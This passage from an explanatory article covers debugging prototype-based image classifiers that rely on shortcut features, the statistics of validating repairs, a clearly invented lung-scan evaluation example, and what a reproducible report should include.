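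After the first correction, the network mostly avoided the branches and sky it had used before, but it began to recognise one species by the sea. A second correction removed that too. In another experiment, the researchers put coloured squares on the training photographs of three species and forbade the network from using them from the start. It reached the accuracy of a network trained on clean photographs, but it occasionally used water, which the researchers had not forbidden.

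On chest X-rays, four rounds of prototypes and corrections raised the F1 score for detecting COVID-19 from 0.26 to 0.54, which is still poor. The researchers did the marking in their own laboratory, so this experiment doesn't show that radiologists would accept the final prototypes.

### Later methods

Donnelly and colleagues compared ProtoPDebug with their own method, which searches for alternative final-layer weights and gives rejected prototypes a weight of exactly zero. They put coloured squares on the training photographs of 100 bird species and trained a network with 1,509 prototypes, 27 of which they judged to clearly show squares. Thirty-one online participants then removed the prototypes they thought showed squares. The new method took an average of 2.1 minutes of computing per participant, while ProtoPDebug took 93.7 minutes.

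One participant had found all 27 prototypes on the researchers' list. With that person's feedback, 21 prototypes in the ProtoPDebug network still showed mostly squares, compared with 7 with the new method. The participant had missed those 7, so the researchers' list was incomplete. The new method leaves the other prototypes unchanged, so some of them may still contain the square without showing it, as in the road-sign network.

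*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) changes the training data instead. Its method, CBDebug, uses the activations of the rejected prototypes to estimate which training images contain the shortcut, then gives more weight to images in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. Suppose 90 of 100 waterbirds appear on water and 10 on land, and the reverse holds for 100 landbirds. If the labels were shuffled, each combination would have about 50 images. Each waterbird on land therefore gets a weight of 50/10 = 5, and each waterbird on water gets 50/90 ≈ 0.56, so the two groups count equally. CBDebug also alters some of the images in which the shortcut and the label agree.

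Enouen and Galhotra tested PIP-Net and a model that uses concepts described in words. They report that accuracy rose by up to 26 per cent on the group where the original network did worst. Retraining seems the better choice for a case like the hip X-rays because it changes the data and not just the weights, but it requires some images that don't follow the usual link between the view and the fracture.

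All these repairs depend on what people can see. Nobody could have marked the JPEG compression in the bird experiment, because the prototypes looked like ordinary heads and wings. People may also reject features that are useful but confusing. *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2023) acknowledges this risk for its own method, which trains a network to satisfy human ratings. The repaired networks also kept some duplicate prototypes.

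### Why a repair needs new data

Researchers usually check a repair by measuring the model's accuracy on images without the shortcut. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of such methods, this mainly confirms that the model avoids the known shortcut, and removing one shortcut can lead the model to rely on another.

Removing a real shortcut can make some predictions worse. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves this for a simple linear model that adds the strength of the genuine evidence and of each shortcut that points to the right label, and subtracts the strength of each shortcut that points to the wrong one. Suppose the genuine signs of a disease have strength 2, a scanner mark 2 and the patient's posture 3. If the mark points to the right diagnosis and the posture to the wrong one, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and the prediction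 is right. Without the mark, the total is 2 − 3 = −1 and the prediction is wrong.

A patient misled by both shortcuts moves from −3 to −1, which is better but still an error. In this model, accuracy on the worst-off group never falls when a shortcut is removed, but accuracy on other groups can. The proof doesn't cover deep networks or prototypes, although Alavi saw signs of the same effect in image networks. A retest should therefore report accuracy separately for patients with and without each suspected shortcut.

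The retest also needs inputs that nobody used to find the fault or choose the repair. If a useless repair has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, ten independent attempts have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one pass (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The team can divide the patients into three sets before testing begins: one for finding faults, one for comparing repairs, and one that nobody uses until the network is final. All the images of one patient belong in the same set. If the final test fails and the team repairs the network again, it needs a new unused set for the next final test.

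### What a clean result can prove

Suppose that an explanation passes on all 200 fresh inputs. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of 200 passes in a row would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This equals 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) = 0.015

so a network whose explanations fail 1.5 per cent of the time would still produce a perfect result in one evaluation out of 20. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, the exact limit is 13.9 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 inputs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1 per cent takes 2,995.

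The Wilson interval gives a slightly higher limit for 200 inputs, 1.9 per cent, because it allows for error in both directions. Neither limit applies to 200 images from ten patients, because images from the same patient aren't independent.

### A complete evaluation, with invented data

Everything in this example is invented, including the medical figures. A network labels lung scans "fibrosis" (scarring) or "healthy" using 20 prototypes. Its training scans came from two hospitals, and hospital A supplied most of the patients with fibrosis. Prototype 7 shows honeycombing, clusters of small air-filled holes that radiologists recognise as a sign of scarring. The team writes down a claim at each level:

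- One prediction: the match with prototype 7 was needed for the "fibrosis" label on patient 31's scan.
- The model in general: the network usually labels a scan "fibrosis" because of honeycombing inside the box for prototype 7.
- The phenomenon: honeycombing is more common in people with fibrosis than in healthy people.

The claim about patient 31 fails if removing prototype 7 doesn't change the label. The claim about the phenomenon fails if honeycombing at a third hospital is no more common in patients with fibrosis than in patients without it. The claim about the model has to meet all eight criteria in the table below.

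The locked set contains 400 new patients, half of them with fibrosis. The network labels 200 of the scans "fibrosis", 184 of them correctly, and the first four tests use all 200. A test passes if its whole 95 per cent interval meets the criterion, fails if the whole interval misses it, and is otherwise undecided.

| Test | Criterion | Result (95% interval) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacken the box | The match score at least halves on 80% of scans or more | 172 of 200, or 86% (80.5 to 90.1) | Pass |
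| Change only pixels outside the box | The score falls by over a fifth on 10% of scans or fewer | 74 of 200, or 37% (31 to 44) | Fail |
| Delete prototype 7 | The label changes on 50% of scans or more | 126 of 200, or 63% (56 to 69) | Pass |
| Add simulated scanner noise | The top prototype changes on 2% of scans or fewer | 0 of 200 (0 to 1.9) | Pass |
| Sort 50 random matches by what they show | 80% or more show honeycombing | 48 of 50, or 96% (87 to 99) | Pass |
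| Retrain with five new seeds | The prototype recurs in 50% of networks or more | 4 of 5, or 80% (38 to 96) | Undecided |
| Three radiologists judge matches and decoys | Acceptance is at least 20 points higher for matches | 36 of 40 against 12 of 40, or 60 points (43 to 77) | Pass |
| Three other radiologists judge true and swapped explanations | Acceptance is at least 15 points higher for true ones | 68 of 80 against 66 of 80, or 2.5 points (−9 to 14) | Fail |

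The radiologists accepted 90 per cent of the matches, yet on 37 per cent of the scans the score depended heavily on pixels outside the box. These results are compatible because the radiologists judged only whether the box shows honeycombing, which it does. In the swap test, they accepted explanations the network hadn't used almost as often as ones it had used.

The network's five passes do not outweigh its two failures, because the result of the outside-the-box test directly contradicts the claim about the model, which is that honeycombing inside the box produces the label. Expert approval cannot make up for that contradiction.

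The outside-the-box test searches for the most harmful change, so the team also tries a milder one on spare scans from the fault-finding set. They keep the boxed region and replace the rest of the scan with another patient's. The score falls by more than a fifth on 9 of 100 scans when the other patient comes from the same hospital, and on 41 of 100 when they come from the other hospital. Both versions leave a visible join around the box, so the join can't explain the difference. The network probably combines honeycombing with something typical of hospital A.

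The claim about patient 31 stands. "Fibrosis" led by 4.1 points and prototype 7 had contributed 5.3, so deleting the prototype changed the label, both on the original scan and on 50 copies with added noise. But the team can say only that the label depended on the match to prototype 7. They can't say it depended on the honeycombing, because changes outside the box lowered the match score by 28 per cent.

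The team rejects the claim about the model. A weaker version, that prototype 7 responds to honeycombing but also to its surroundings, fits all the results. Since the team formed this version after seeing the results, it is a hypothesis to test on the next set of patients.

The claim about the phenomenon rests on a measurement at the third hospital, where radiologists who had never seen the network's output found honeycombing in 33 of 60 patients with fibrosis and 2 of 60 healthy people. The network provides no support for the claim.

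The team could retrain the network with equal numbers of both diagnoses from each hospital. It would then need new patients for the final test, because it has already used the 400 in the locked set to find the fault.

### What to report

Another group can repeat an evaluation only if the report gives:

- the claims, the failure criteria and the date on which the team fixed them;
- the code, the trained weights, the random seeds and the exact similarity formula;
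- the source of the data, the exclusions, the file processing and the division of patients into sets;
- the source file and label of every prototype, and the number of prototypes before and after each repair;
- the method for drawing the box, including its cut-off;
- the settings of each test, such as the size of the change, the pixel scale and the replacement values;
- the reviewers' qualifications, what they saw, the wording of the questions and the full table of answers;
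- counts and intervals for every test, with wrong predictions shown separately;
- every repair the team tried, including those it abandoned, and the data it used to judge each one.

If privacy rules prevent a hospital from sharing scans, the team can still share the activations and final weights. Other researchers can use these to repeat the test that deletes a prototype, but not the tests that change pixels.

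Details easily go missing from published repairs. Nauta and colleagues identify 43 patch-related prototypes, but switching them off reduces the total by only 38, from 113 to 75, and a table elsewhere in the paper gives the original total as 119. Some of the 43 may already have had zero weight, and a numbered list would have shown whether they did. Bontempelli and colleagues published their code, settings and data processing, which is much better than usual, but their text reports an average over 15 runs and the caption for the same experiment gives 17.

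Regulators ask for some of this in general terms. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026) write in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* that the US Food and Drug Administration's action plan for medical software and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation emphasise transparency, documentation and human oversight. But both documents predate 2025, and a developer could supply documentation without testing whether any box is in the right place, so they don't establish that any journal, regulator or reporting guideline of 2025 or 2026 requires the tests described here. A team should check the current rules of its journal and regulator before it fixes the plan, because a requirement discovered later may call for data that nobody collected.
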